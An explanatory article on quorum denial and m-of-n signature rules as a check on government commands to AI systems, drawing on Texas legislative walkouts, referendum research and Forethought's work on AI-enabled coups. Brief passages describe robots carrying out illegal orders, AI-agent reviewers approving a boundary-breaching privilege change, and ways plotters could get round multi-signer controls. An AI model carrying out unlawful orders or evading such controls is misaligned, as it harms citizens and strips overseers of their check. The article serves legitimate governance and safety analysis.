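# Quorum Boycotts and Withheld Signatures: Minority Vetoes over Government AI Commands

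## What is a quorum, and why require one before a government AI acts?

The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that more than 50 Democratic members of the Texas House of Representatives left the state in August 2025 to keep the Republican majority from redrawing the state's congressional districts. They would almost certainly have lost the vote if they had stayed. Without them, the House had too few members present to hold a vote, and it could not pass anything for two weeks.

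A quorum is the minimum participation or support that a body needs before its decision is valid. Parliaments, company boards and village associations set one so that a handful of members cannot act for everybody. The Texas constitution sets one for the state legislature, and *In re Greg Abbott*, the Texas Supreme Court's 2026 decision on the walkout, quotes the clause: "Two-thirds of each House shall constitute a quorum to do business." This is a participation quorum because it counts the members present, however they vote. An approval quorum counts only the members who say yes. Quorum denial is when members stay away, or officials withhold a signature, to stop the body from acting.

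Since 2025, some researchers have proposed extending approval quorums to the orders that governments give powerful AI systems, because they fear coups. The mechanisms for such a rule come from computer security.

### A command that needs four signatures

Suppose a defence ministry operates several hundred autonomous drones, and their control software accepts an order to patrol a city only if at least four of five named officials have signed it. Each official is a signer, a person or office whose digital signature counts towards authorizing a command. The rule is an example of m-of-n authorization, in which a command runs only if at least m of n signers (here, four of five) sign it.

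An officer drafts the order and sends it to all five signers. Each one who agrees signs it with a private key, a long secret number that nobody else should hold. The control software has a matching public key for every signer and checks each signature against it. Once it has valid signatures from four different people on the same text, it passes the order to the drones.

According to *Digital Signatures*, from the US standards agency NIST, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has changed it since. Changes can be detected because the signer's software computes the signature from a short fingerprint of the text, known as a hash. If someone alters the name of the city after three officials have signed, the hash changes and all three signatures stop matching. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, published in February 2023, adds non-repudiation,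 which means that whoever receives the signed text can show a third party, such as a court, that the signature came from that signer, who cannot easily disown it later. This may matter most for a government command, because it leaves at least four names attached to the order.

A signature doesn't prove that the order was lawful or wise, or that the signer understood it. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a case in which several reviewers receive an identical request to give a software account more power over a live system. Every reviewer authenticates correctly, follows the voting procedure and signs on time, yet together they approve a change that breaches the boundary they were supposed to protect. The reviewers are AI agents, which may share training data, tools or evidence and so make the same mistake. Five officials who all rely on one intelligence briefing could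 presumably fail in the same way.

A missing signature doesn't prove that an official objects to the order. The official may instead be asleep, locked out of the system, or under arrest. A signed refusal, which records the official's "no", would distinguish an objection from these other cases.

The default outcome is what happens if the body reaches no decision, whether or not anyone can explain why officials stayed silent. If the patrol order needs four signatures and only three officials sign, the drones stay on the ground. But if the drones are already over the city and the order to withdraw them also needs four signatures, the default is that they keep flying, and two silent officials can hold them there. Whether withholding a signature restrains force therefore depends on which command needs the signatures.

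Computer scientists judge quorum systems by two properties, safety and liveness. Here, safety means that no command runs without proper authorization, and liveness means that a properly supported command is eventually authorized. *Secret Quorums* (2024) illustrates the difference with digital currencies, where some participants, called validators, vote on whether each payment is genuine. A validator who approves spending the same money twice threatens safety, and one who does not respond threatens liveness. *Safe Voting* (2020) applies both properties to elections in which some honest members do not vote and some ballots come from fake identities. It judges safety by the wishes of all honest members, including those who did not vote, so an outcome that satisfies everyone who voted can still be unsafe.

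The two properties pull the threshold in opposite directions. He and Yu keep separate budgets for the ways in which a committee can fail, and the basic counting needs only a few letters. Say that up to f of the n signers are corrupt, and will sign or withhold as suits them. Of the remaining signers, up to e may endorse a bad order by honest mistake, and up to u may fail to endorse a good one because they are ill, undecided or out of reach. A bad order can then collect f + e signatures, so m has to be larger than that. A good order can count on only n − f − u signatures, so m can be no larger than that:

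f + e < m ≤ n − f − u

With five signers, and with f, e and u each equal to one, m must be more than two and at most three, so only a 3-of-5 rule works. The 4-of-5 rule for the drones is safe on these numbers, but it loses liveness whenever one corrupt official stays silent and one honest official is in hospital. If two honest officials may be out of reach at once, no threshold meets both conditions, and the ministry has to appoint more signers or accept one of the two failures. In He and Yu's model, the budgets for error and unavailability are estimates that hold with a chosen probability, and nobody has such estimates for ministers and generals.

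### The fear behind the proposals

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, bases its argument on this dependence. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and a wider workforce, which distributes power, and human reluctance to follow illegal orders has been "a crucial check on power". A leader who could replace those people with AI systems loyal to one person would no longer need their consent. The replacement would not have to be complete, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

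Several South Korean commanders exercised this check in 2024 when they refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought judges in a later article that their refusal probably prevented something worse. Civil servants can use the same power less openly by carrying out an order so slowly that it lapses.

Forethought expects developers to face pressure to make military and government AI systems follow the law, but it foresees problems from haste and conflicting instructions. In one of its scenarios, a military threatened by a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and the robots then carry out some illegal orders. Forethought would also train such systems to refuse unlawful orders, so a rule requiring human approval is a second safeguard, useful when the AI's own judgement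 fails or someone has tampered with it.

For that second line, the paper recommends that no single person be able to control enough military AI to stage a coup, and an appendix sketches two designs for this. In the first, orders follow the usual chain of command. Lower-ranking officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general can direct a large force only through human subordinates. In the second, a large force acts as a single unit, but its orders take effect only after several senior figures have approved them. Larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order.

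Forethought presents these as two routes to one end, but refusal works differently in each. Under the first design, a colonel who refuses withdraws one group of weapons and the rest of the force can still move, much as in a human army. Under the second, refusals have no effect until too few people are left to approve the order, and then the entire force stops. Only the second design is m-of-n authorization in the strict sense, and it makes the decisions of a few people matter much more.

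The same paper applies the idea outside the armed forces. It suggests that access to AI models without safety guardrails could require several parties' permission, and that AI systems might decline to help with research that could be misused unless several people have explicitly signed off.

Forethought calls its rules preliminary and says it is very unsure which would work best. The rule on distributed control addresses only flawed command structures, one of the paper's four military routes to a coup. It would not stop weapons whose developer had secretly made them loyal to someone else, weapons seized by a hacker, or a private force built in secret, because the orders in those cases would not have to pass the signers. Forethought also concedes that overcautious rules could considerably reduce productivity, which would make them harder to introduce and give a power-seeking leader an easier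 excuse to remove them.

A year later, the proposal had advanced only a little. Forethought's 2026 list, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, calls for more people to work out rules that would make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opposition. Its four examples are technical guardrails, limits on how much autonomous force one human can command, geofencing (software that confines a weapon to a set area) and "multi-party authorization schemes". The list does not say who would sign, how many signatures an order would need or what would happen if they didn't arrive. Forethought considers the work urgent because in the United States only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, which the department could rescind at any time, and no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. It sees an opening in the defence and intelligence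 bills that Congress has to pass every year. It also accepts that some of its rules may slow adoption, and prefers safeguards that do not reduce capability much.

### What governments require today

Two-person rules are common in computer security. The US government's catalogue of security controls includes one for "dual authorization", and myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces its text. Two authorized individuals must approve a privileged command before it runs, and each organization chooses which commands the control covers. The accompanying guidance suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. It also tells organizations to weigh the danger of waiting for a second person when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response, which is a concern about liveness. SPARTA's *AC-3(2)*, an entry in a catalogue of defences for space systems, connects the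 same control to a two-person rule for anyone with command access to a spacecraft. An agency could already apply these 2-of-n rules to an AI system, but the general control doesn't require it to.

Guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, mostly focuses on human approval. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), the American civilian agency among them, highlighted the document's advice to limit agents' autonomy and access to critical systems. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want human approval to stay in place for high-impact actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in August that a human should review,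 approve and monitor what agents do. Singapore's IMDA, which regulates information technology and media, asks organizations to define checkpoints where a human must approve high-stakes or irreversible steps. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wants government agencies to make human intervention possible for such actions.

One official can give approval in this sense. That may be enough to catch an agent's mistake, but it offers little protection when the approving official is the threat, as in a coup.

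As of late 2026, no published government rule is known to require several signatures on commands to AI systems. This is only weak evidence that no such rule exists, because it rests on civil and cybersecurity guidance, and a requirement for military systems would more likely appear in a defence directive, a draft bill or a classified order. On the public record, two-person control of sensitive commands is established practice, human approval of consequential AI actions is official advice, and an m-of-n rule for a government's AI commands is still a proposal.

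Under the proposal, each extra signature that a would-be dictator must obtain also reduces by one the number of people needed to stop a lawful order. A group just large enough to prevent a decision by itself is called a blocking set, and under an m-of-n rule it has n − m + 1 members. With five signers, a blocking set has three members if three signatures are required, two if four are required, and one if all five are required. Once the threshold rises above a bare majority, a minority of the signers can block an order.

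The Texas House has 150 members and needs 100 present, so 51 absences halt it, as the Texas Tribune (2025) explained when the Democrats left. Digital currencies can have almost the same threshold. The standard design in *Secret Quorums* has 3f + 1 validators, of whom up to f may be corrupt. It requires 2f + 1 votes so that any two quorums share at least one honest validator and contradictory payments cannot both pass. If f is 50, there are 151 validators, 101 votes are needed, and 51 silent validators can stop the system. In both cases, just over a third can block what all the others support, whether they are resisting a seizure of power or an ordinary decision they dislike.

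## When does staying away block more than voting no?

Staying away blocks more than voting no when a rule counts the people present rather than the votes in favour. The Texas Democrats could hold up the new map only by leaving, because members who stayed to vote no would still have counted towards the House's quorum. In a digital currency that needs 101 of 151 votes to approve a payment, a validator who dislikes the payment can vote no or stay silent with the same effect, because only votes in favour count.

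A body can also use a rejection quorum, under which a proposal fails once a set number of members vote no, even if everyone else supports it. Participation, approval and rejection quorums can all give a minority a veto, but the minority has to do something different to use each one.

### How many people it takes

Suppose a body has n members and a participation quorum of q. It cannot act if q − 1 or fewer of them turn up. When b members stay away and everybody else attends, n − b are present, so the boycott works if

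n − b ≤ q − 1, which means b ≥ n − q + 1

The blocking set therefore has n − q + 1 members. The same reasoning gives n − m + 1 for an m-of-n signature rule. If b signers do not sign, at most n − b signatures can arrive, and the command fails when n − b is m − 1 or less. For a participation quorum, b counts only absent members, while for a signature rule it counts everyone who does not sign, including those who refused, ignored the request or never saw it.

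For the Texas House, the formula gives 150 − 100 + 1 = 51 absences to break quorum. If all 150 members attended and voted, opponents would instead need 75 votes to defeat a bill on a tie.

The Oregon Senate has 30 members and a quorum of 20, so 11 absences are enough to deny a quorum. The state constitution requires a majority of all elected members to pass most bills, according to a resolution in the Oregon Legislative Assembly. Such a bill needs 16 yes votes in the Senate, so 15 senators can block it by withholding theirs, four more than a walkout requires.

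Two amendments proposed in Oregon would remove the advantage that walking out has over voting no. One would require two-thirds of all elected members to pass bills in the regular sessions of even-numbered years. Bills would then need 20 votes in the Senate, so 11 senators could block them by voting no. The other, proposed in a separate resolution, would lower the quorum to a majority. A walkout would then need 15 senators, the same number needed to deny a bill its 16 votes.

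Few minority parties in American state legislatures can block a vote by staying away. According to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*, only Oregon, Texas, Indiana and Tennessee set the quorum at two-thirds. Almost every other state requires a bare majority, so the majority party can form a quorum alone if all its members show up.

Vacancies also change how many members it takes to block. *House reaches quorum*, from the teachers' association TCTA, reports that two resignations during an earlier Texas walkout lowered the quorum from 100 to 99. With 148 members left, the number of absentees needed to block a quorum fell from 51 to 50. The effect is much larger on a small panel whose threshold does not adjust. If a command needs four signatures from a panel of five and one signer resigns, any one of the remaining four can block it by not signing.

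### One panel under three rules

Suppose seven officials decide whether a government AI system may carry out a certain command. They could work under any of these rules:

- An attendance rule: at least six members must be present, and a majority of the votes decides.
- A signature rule: at least five members must sign.
- An objection rule: a majority of the votes decides, unless three members sign objections.

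Under the attendance rule, the seven-member panel can act only if six members are present. If two members oppose a command and both attend to vote no, they lose 5 to 2. If both stay away, only five members are present and the panel cannot act. This works only if they stay away together. If one of them comes in to argue the case and vote no, that opponent becomes the sixth member present, and the command passes 5 to 1.

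Under the signature rule, two opponents can't block a command, because the other five can sign it, but three can, because that leaves only four signatures. It makes no difference whether the three send signed refusals, leave the request unopened or do some of each, and they don't need to agree on a plan.

The objection rule reverses the incentive to stay away. If three opponents stay away, the other four members pass the command 4 to 0, but if the three sign objections instead, they stop it even though the other four favour it.

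| Rule for the seven-member panel | Members who can block by staying away | Members who can block by voting no or objecting, if all seven take part |
|---|---|---|
| Six must attend, majority of votes decides | 2 | 4 |
| Five must sign | 3 | 3 |
| Majority of votes decides unless three object | 7 | 3 |

The last row shows seven because, with no quorum requirement, a single yes vote is a majority if nobody else attends. Absence therefore blocks a measure only when every member stays away.

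These differences matter when someone tries to misuse the system. Under the objection rule, a plotter can remove the veto by locking three objectors out of their accounts or having them arrested. Under the signature rule, the same arrests leave only four people who can sign, so the plotter is at least one signature short. But an accident or enemy attack that disables three honest signers also stops every command, including those everyone wants.

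### Four choices instead of two

Textbook voting offers two options, but a member of a real committee has at least four: vote yes, vote no, attend and abstain, or stay at home. Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a quorum*, worked out how these choices interact with different majorities and quorums. Write Y, N, A and H for the numbers of members who choose each option, with H for home. A simple majority requires only that Y be larger than N. The three quorums add one of these conditions:

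- participation quorum: Y + A + N ≥ q
- approval quorum: Y ≥ m
- rejection quorum: N < r, where r is the number of no votes that kills a proposal

Laruelle and Valenciano rank one voting option below another if a member's switch to it can hurt the proposal but never help it. Under a simple majority, yes ranks highest, abstaining and staying home tie in the middle, and no ranks lowest. An opponent should therefore vote no. This choice is weakly dominant, meaning it never gives the opponent a worse result than another choice and sometimes gives a better one.

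Under a participation quorum, yes votes, no votes and abstentions all count equally as attendance, so only staying home counts against the proposal. When a body also requires a simple majority, a no vote makes the majority harder to reach but helps meet the quorum. Neither voting no nor staying home is therefore always the better choice for an opponent.

Under the attendance rule, an opponent on the seven-member panel can sometimes block a command only by staying away, and sometimes only by voting no. Suppose five members support a command and a sixth is ill. If the opponent attends and votes no, the command passes 5 to 1, but if the opponent stays home, it fails for lack of a quorum. Now suppose the other six members all attend, and three vote yes, two vote no and one abstains. If the opponent stays home, there is still a quorum and the command passes 3 to 2, whereas a no vote would tie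 the count at 3 to 3 and the command would fail. The opponent therefore has to guess what the others will do, and a wrong guess helps the command pass.

Approval and rejection quorums do not give opponents this reason to stay away. An approval quorum counts only yes votes, so a no vote cannot help a proposal reach the quorum and may still help outvote its supporters. A rejection quorum gives opponents another reason to vote no, because only no votes count towards it. Laruelle and Valenciano prove that voting no is weakly dominant for an opponent under a simple majority rule with either quorum.

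The part of their analysis most useful for m-of-n signing covers what they call an absolute majority, where the yes votes must exceed a fixed share of the entire membership. Voting no, abstaining and staying home are then equivalent. The 5-of-7 signature rule works this way. Five yes votes always outnumber the remaining two, so there is no need to compare yes votes with no votes, and any member who doesn't sign has the same effect on the result, whether they refuse, abstain or stay away.

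Parliaments combine majority and quorum rules in different ways. By Laruelle and Valenciano's account, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives and the Italian Chamber of Deputies combined a simple majority with a participation quorum of half the members, which can make a boycott worthwhile. Turkey's parliament required a third of all members to attend, and both a majority of those present and a quarter of all members to vote in favour. Britain's House of Commons had a quorum of 40 out of 650, so a boycott would have needed 611 members to block a vote, more than any minority has. Until 1890, the US House counted only members who voted yes or no towards its quorum, so members could break a quorum by being present but not voting.

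Laruelle and Valenciano also propose a rule of their own, the "majority of non abstaining voters". A proposal passes if

Y > ½(Y + H + N)

Members who stay home count the same as members who vote no, while those who attend and abstain are not counted. Since the four groups add up to n, the condition is the same as 2Y + A > n, which implies that Y + A is more than half of n. The rule therefore has an implicit quorum, because more than half the members must attend and either support the proposal or abstain. Yet opponents gain nothing by leaving. Two boycotters on the seven-member panel would lose by 5 to 2, just as if they had voted no.

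As of 2010, Laruelle and Valenciano knew of no parliament that had adopted the rule. It would suit officials who must stand aside over a conflict of interest, since they could record an abstention without counting as opponents. But one yes and six abstentions could pass a command. Adding an approval quorum fixes this, and voting no still has the same effect as staying home.

### Do approval quorums work better?

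Most research on these incentives concerns referendums, where low turnout can keep an existing law in place, and opponents of reform have openly exploited this. *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, a 2013 paper by Maniquet and Morelli, describes Italy's 2005 votes on embryo research and fertility treatment, when the Vatican and Catholic bishops encouraged people to abstain. Large majorities of those who voted wanted the restrictions lifted, but only about a quarter of the electorate took part, too few for the results to count. In *Referendums in Europe*, the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, calls an approval quorum "considerably preferable" because a participation quorum leads opponents to urge abstention even when they are very much in the minority.

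Maniquet and Morelli give this preference a mathematical basis. In their model, a large electorate consists of people who want a reform, people who want the status quo and people who don't care. Nobody knows exactly how many will be able to vote. With a participation quorum, it is always an equilibrium for every supporter of the status quo to stay home, meaning that none of them could do better by being the only one to vote. A single no vote cannot outvote the reformers, but it might lift turnout over the threshold.

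A boycott can produce two kinds of wrong result. With a participation quorum of 40 percent, a reform that 35 percent of the electorate supports and 20 percent opposes would pass if everyone with a preference voted. If the opponents boycott, turnout is only 35 percent and the reform fails. But if 45 percent support the reform and 50 percent oppose it, opponents who stay home to keep turnout below the quorum will fail, because the supporters meet it by themselves. The reform then passes even though more people oppose it than support it.

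With an approval quorum, everyone in the model votes for what they want. Maniquet and Morelli prove that it produces the intended result in a wider range of electorates than a participation quorum with the same threshold, even when the designer's aim is high participation. But an approval quorum of 40 percent would also block the reform that has 35 percent support. A boycott cannot backfire once the threshold reaches half the electorate, because reformers who can reach it alone are then at least as numerous as their opponents. At that level, the two quorums serve a designer who wants high participation equally well. The thresholds in Texas and Oregon are above half, so backfiring is not the danger there.

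The model's main result also leaves out the effort of voting. Maniquet and Morelli argue that including it would not change their conclusion. Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023) disagree in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*. They find that when voting takes effort for everyone, the two quorums often lead to identical behaviour, and where behaviour differs, the effect on results is usually small. Under both quorums, opponents of change may stay home and rely on low turnout.

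They also find that an opponent's vote can never alter the result when an approval quorum is above half the voters. Under the 5-of-7 rule, the command passes if five members sign and fails if fewer do, whether the others vote no or stay silent. Voting no and staying silent therefore block equally well, consistent with Laruelle and Valenciano's result, but an opponent who finds voting even slightly burdensome does better to stay silent. Under a participation quorum of five, by contrast, there is also a stable outcome in which all seven vote, provided that the burden of voting is small enough.

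Turnout depends on party leaders as well as individual voters. Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, model two parties that spend money to bring out their supporters. In their worked example, without a quorum, half the electorate votes and each side has an even chance of winning. With a participation quorum of 40 percent, the party defending the status quo spends nothing and waits for the vote to fail. Expected turnout drops to 35 percent, which misses the quorum, although turnout without the quorum would have been high enough to meet it. With a quorum of 25 percent, the defending party also stops campaigning, but the reform's chance of winning rises to 59 percent. Maniquet and Morelli acknowledge that their distinction between the two quorums largely disappears in models where parties mobilize voters.

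Herrera and Mattozzi also cite a count of local property tax votes in Oregon, which from 1997 needed a turnout of 50 percent. Of 1,117 measures, 141 failed because of the turnout rule. In about 70 of those cases, staying home defeated a tax that would have passed if just enough of the absent voters had turned up to reach the quorum and all had voted no. The count doesn't show how many of the absent voters intended this, and many may not have cared.

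### The Heidelberg experiment

In a laboratory, researchers can tell deliberate abstention from indifference because they know which side each participant is on. *What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) reports an experiment with 216 students at the University of Heidelberg, in 24 groups of nine. It compared four rules: no quorum, a participation quorum of four voters, an approval quorum of three yes votes, and a rejection quorum of four no votes. Each group played 48 rounds, some without a quorum and the rest under one of the three quorums, so eight groups tested each quorum.

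At the start of each round, the computer assigned each student to the side of the status quo or of change, without using those words. The students knew how likely each preference was but not which side the others were on. Each then stated the most they would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points. The computer drew a random cost from the same range, and the student paid it and voted only if it was no higher than the stated amount. Because every cost was equally likely, a student who offered 39 points had roughly a 39 percent chance of voting. Members of the winning side earned 425 points whether or not they had voted. Anyone who voted received another 25 points, to represent the satisfaction some people get from doing a civic duty.

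The participation quorum kept defenders of the status quo away. When they expected a clear majority on their side, their average offer fell from 66 points without a quorum to 39 with one. It fell from 67 to 40 when they expected a narrow majority for the status quo, from 46 to 25 when they expected a narrow majority for change, and from 31 to 20 when they expected a clear majority for change. Supporters of change mostly offered more with the quorum, but in three of the four situations this did not make up for the votes lost on the other side.

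The other two quorums had quite different effects. Under the approval quorum, defenders of the status quo offered significantly less only when they expected to have a clear majority, and the drop was small, from 66 to 58. Under the rejection quorum, more of them turned out when they expected to be outnumbered. Their offers rose from 46 to 61 against a narrow majority and from 31 to 43 against a clear one.

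From these offers, Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues calculated how often the status quo would win in a group of nine, in percent:

| Supporters of the status quo and of change | No quorum | Participation quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 89 | 84 | 93 | 96 |
| 5 and 4 | 66 | 61 | 70 | 81 |
| 4 and 5 | 34 | 38 | 38 | 52 |
| 3 and 6 | 11 | 22 | 15 | 20 |

The participation quorum made the minority more likely to win in every row, whether it wanted to keep the status quo or change it. The approval quorum gave the status quo four extra points in every row. The rejection quorum protected the status quo most when opinion was close, and gave four defenders a better than even chance against five opponents.

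The researchers also looked for outright boycotts, in which a student offered nothing and so was nearly certain not to vote. Only the participation quorum made these significantly more common. In an earlier experiment by the same team, which did not include the 25-point reward, approval quorums also encouraged boycotts. The good result for approval quorums may therefore depend on some people being willing to take part even when their vote cannot matter.

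The experiment used an approval quorum of three out of nine, so four no votes could still defeat three yes votes, and defenders of the status quo had a practical reason to take part. Vorobyev and colleagues show that this reason disappears once the threshold is above half. The experiment did not test a rule of that kind, such as 5-of-7 signing.

### From voters to officials

The blocking formulas and Laruelle and Valenciano's ranking of the four choices hold for seven people as well as for seven million. Both assume that every member counts equally. If a rule requires a particular person's signature, such as the defence minister's, that person alone is a blocking set, whatever the values of m and n.

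Predictions about behaviour are much less certain to carry over to a panel of seven officials. Maniquet and Morelli assume a very large electorate, in which nobody knows how many others will vote. Seven officials can telephone one another, and the two opponents under the attendance rule could organize a boycott in a single conversation, whereas thousands of voters would need parties or churches to organize one. The student groups in Heidelberg were the right size for a panel, but the computer reshuffled the sides every round, so no lasting factions could form, and students risked only points.

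Officials face different risks from voters because their signatures and refusals carry their names. A leader who wants the command carried out can dismiss, threaten or replace anyone who withholds support. That might make officials more inclined to stay silent than the models predict. A sense of duty, or fear of a later inquiry, could instead push them to refuse on the record. No experiment here measures which effect is stronger. Referendum models also treat a failed vote as final, whereas an officer can send the same command to the signers again an hour later.

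### Why is the signature missing?

Under m-of-n signing, a boycott blocks no more than open refusal does. Three of the seven signers can stop a 5-of-7 command either by staying silent or by signing a refusal. But silence leaves the other officials unsure of the reason, and the reason affects what they ought to do next. They should probably look for a substitute if a signer is in hospital, but not if the signer thinks the order is illegal.

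The record of signatures can leave great doubt about what the missing signers think. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) treats the votes already cast as evidence about people who have not yet voted. It assumes that votes arrive at random times unrelated to their content, and that before the first vote every level of support is equally likely. If four of seven signers have approved a command and three have not replied, the paper's formula gives a 55 in 56 chance, or about 98 percent, that at least one of the three supports it. If the three are boycotting, the chance is zero, even though the record looks identical.

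Bhatt and colleagues' method worked well when tested on referendums held by Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote on how to run it. Allowing a 2 percent risk of error, it would have settled the median vote on day 11 of 28, and it differed from the result at the deadline in fewer than 2 percent of cases. But the method takes turnout as given, so it does not account for the people who matter most on a panel of officials, those who stay silent because they expect their silence to block the proposal.

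A plain signature rule avoids guesswork by ignoring why a signature is missing. He and Yu do the same in their model, where a rejection, an abstention and a missed deadline all count as missing support for a good command. This is enough to calculate whether the command will run, but not to decide whether to repair a network link, appoint a deputy or reconsider the order.

Some laws treat absence differently depending on its cause. In Texas, an attack suspends the legislature's quorum requirement, and bills then need only the usual proportion of the members present and voting (Public.Law, *Tex. Gov't Code Section 304.011*). An attack is a public event, so nobody has to ask each missing member for an explanation. A similar exception for signers would be harder to apply, because a plotter could cut off the likely objectors and then declare an emergency.

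Signed refusals would remove much of the doubt, but the voting rule gives officials no reason to send them, because a refusal blocks no more than silence does. A vindictive superior could also use a signed refusal to identify whom to replace. Officials who object but fear retaliation may well leave the request unanswered, and their colleagues then can't tell from the missing signature whether they objected or lost their connection.

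## Can absent members be forced back? The Texas record

The Texas Democrats who broke quorum in August 2025 were open about their reasons. One of them, Gina Hinojosa, told an interviewer that her party was too small to defeat the new congressional map but did "have the numbers to stop business on the floor of the House". *Opening Brief on the Merits for the State of Texas* (Office of the Attorney General of Texas, 2025) quotes her and twelve other members explaining their absence. The state collected these statements to persuade the Texas Supreme Court to remove all thirteen from office. By then the House had tried arrest warrants and daily fines.

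### The power to compel attendance

Texas has had a two-thirds quorum since 1836, when it was an independent republic. The clause that sets the quorum also lets the members who turn up, even when they are too few to do business, adjourn from day to day and "compel the attendance of absent members" using methods and penalties set by their chamber. The House's main method is arrest. Under its Rule 5, a majority of those present can send the sergeant-at-arms, the officer who enforces order in the chamber, to arrest anyone absent without a sufficient excuse.

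Nineteen Democrats challenged this power in August 2021, four weeks after leaving the state to block a bill on voting rules. A trial judge in Austin barred their arrest for 14 days without first hearing from the governor or the Speaker. The Texas Supreme Court suspended that order and then, on August 17, told the judge to withdraw it. The Texas Tribune (2021) reports that the court had also blocked a Harris County ruling that protected absent members.

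The nineteen argued that the House could compel them only by "making insistent requests and engaging in meaningful debate". In their view, Texas had set its quorum at two-thirds so that a united minority of more than a third could halt business. They also relied on a separate clause that protects legislators from arrest during a session.

The Texas Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. The justices reasoned that attendance is a physical state, and they knew of no way to compel it in an unwilling person without physical restraint. House rules from 1855 already allowed messengers to take absentees into custody. In *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1880), the US Supreme Court had read a nearly identical clause in the federal constitution as allowing Congress to imprison absent members. The privilege from arrest covered members attending a session or travelling to and from one, but not those deliberately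 avoiding it. The Texas justices accepted that the two-thirds rule makes "quorum-breaking" possible, but the same sentence of the state constitution authorizes the remaining members to engage in "quorum-forcing".

The power to compel attendance doesn't extend to votes. A member whom officers bring back can still speak against the bill and vote no, so compulsion can break the boycott without dictating the vote. A signature rule has no equivalent, because a reluctant signer's presence adds nothing to the count, and forcing that person to sign would defeat the purpose of asking for consent.

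The power also works only if the absentees are within reach of Texas officers. The nineteen had assumed, like earlier quorum-breakers, that they had to leave the state to avoid arrest.

### From the Killer Bees to the voting bill

Texas legislators were breaking quorum at least as early as 1870, in a dispute over a militia bill. Texas Legal Guide's *Article III, Section 10 of the Texas Constitution* describes the 1979 walkout as probably the best known. That May, twelve Democratic state senators, nicknamed the Killer Bees, went into hiding to stop a bill that would have held the presidential primary on an earlier date than the state primaries. They expected the bill to help John Connally, a former governor seeking the Republican presidential nomination, because conservative Democrats could vote for him in the presidential primary and still vote in the Democratic state primary. Most of them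 hid in a small apartment in Austin while police searched for them. After about four and a half days, with the regular session nearly over, the Senate's leader gave up on the bill.

In 2003 Texas Democrats walked out twice to block a new congressional map, but only delayed it. In May, more than 50 House members went to Oklahoma for four days. By the time they returned, the House's deadline for considering its own bills had passed, and the map was dead for that session. Governor Rick Perry then called special sessions. When the second began in late July, eleven Democratic senators left for New Mexico and stayed away until it ended 30 days later. One of them came home in early September, and the rest were too few to deny the Senate a quorum again. The Legislature passed a map in a third special session that October.

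The 2021 dispute followed a similar course. In May, House Democrats blocked a voting bill by leaving the chamber shortly before the regular session's midnight deadline. Governor Greg Abbott put the subject on the agenda of a special session in July, and more than 50 Democrats flew to Washington. That session expired without a quorum, so Abbott called another. By August 19, two days after the ruling on arrests, enough members had returned for the House to resume business, and the bill passed before the end of the month. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Texas high court rejects removal of Democratic lawmakers who led quorum break* describes the 2003 and 2021 walkouts as temporary victories.

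| Walkout | Who stayed away | How long | What they opposed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1979 | 12 senators | About 4½ days | Separate presidential primary | Dropped |
| May 2003 | More than 50 House members | 4 days | New congressional map | Died in that session, passed in October |
| July to September 2003 | 11 senators | Over a month | New congressional map | Passed in October |
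| July to August 2021 | More than 50 House members | 38 days | Voting restrictions | Passed in August |
| August 2025 | More than 50 House members | 15 days | New congressional map | Passed in August |

### Two weeks in August 2025

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 President Donald Trump asked Texas Republicans to redraw theirs mid-decade, with a map that could give their party up to five more seats in Congress. Governor Greg Abbott called a special session for July 21 on redistricting, flood relief and election law. Democratic legislators attended hearings for two weeks, and on August 3 more than 50 of them left for Illinois, New York and Massachusetts.

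When the absent members left Texas, they stopped flood relief as well as the redistricting map. An official whose signature is required for government AI commands can be more selective, withholding approval from one command while signing the next.

On August 4 the members still in Austin took a roll call, found no quorum and ordered the sergeant-at-arms to bring in the absentees. The Speaker signed arrest warrants the same day, and Abbott sent the state police to look for them. Officers visited lawmakers' homes across Texas. But the warrants were civil, meant to secure attendance rather than to prosecute a crime, and Texas officers could not serve them in Chicago. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, asked courts in other states to enforce them. An Illinois judge declined on August 13. *In re Abbott*, Levitt's guide to redistricting litigation, still listed another out-of-state attempt as pending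 in May 2026.

The first special session ended on Friday, August 15, without a quorum. Abbott called a second one, and enough Democrats returned on Monday for the House to resume work. The new map passed on August 20 by 88 votes to 52 (FOX 4, *Texas House Democrats fined over $9,000 each for 2025 quorum break*). The 88 supporters were twelve short of a quorum, so the map could pass only if at least twelve other members were present. Abbott signed it on August 29. A lower federal court later found the map to be a racial gerrymander, but the US Supreme Court allowed Texas to use it in the 2026 elections.

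People involved gave incompatible accounts of why the Democrats came back. Chief Justice Jimmy Blacklock (2026), in *In re State of Texas*, wrote that the House had used only "modest measures", including withholding money from absent members, and that these had "proved effective". Abbott's spokesman credited the governor's lawsuit. But two days after the Democrats returned, the Texas Attorney General's office told the court that the absentees' tactics had succeeded and that the Legislature's powers over members outside the state were illusory.

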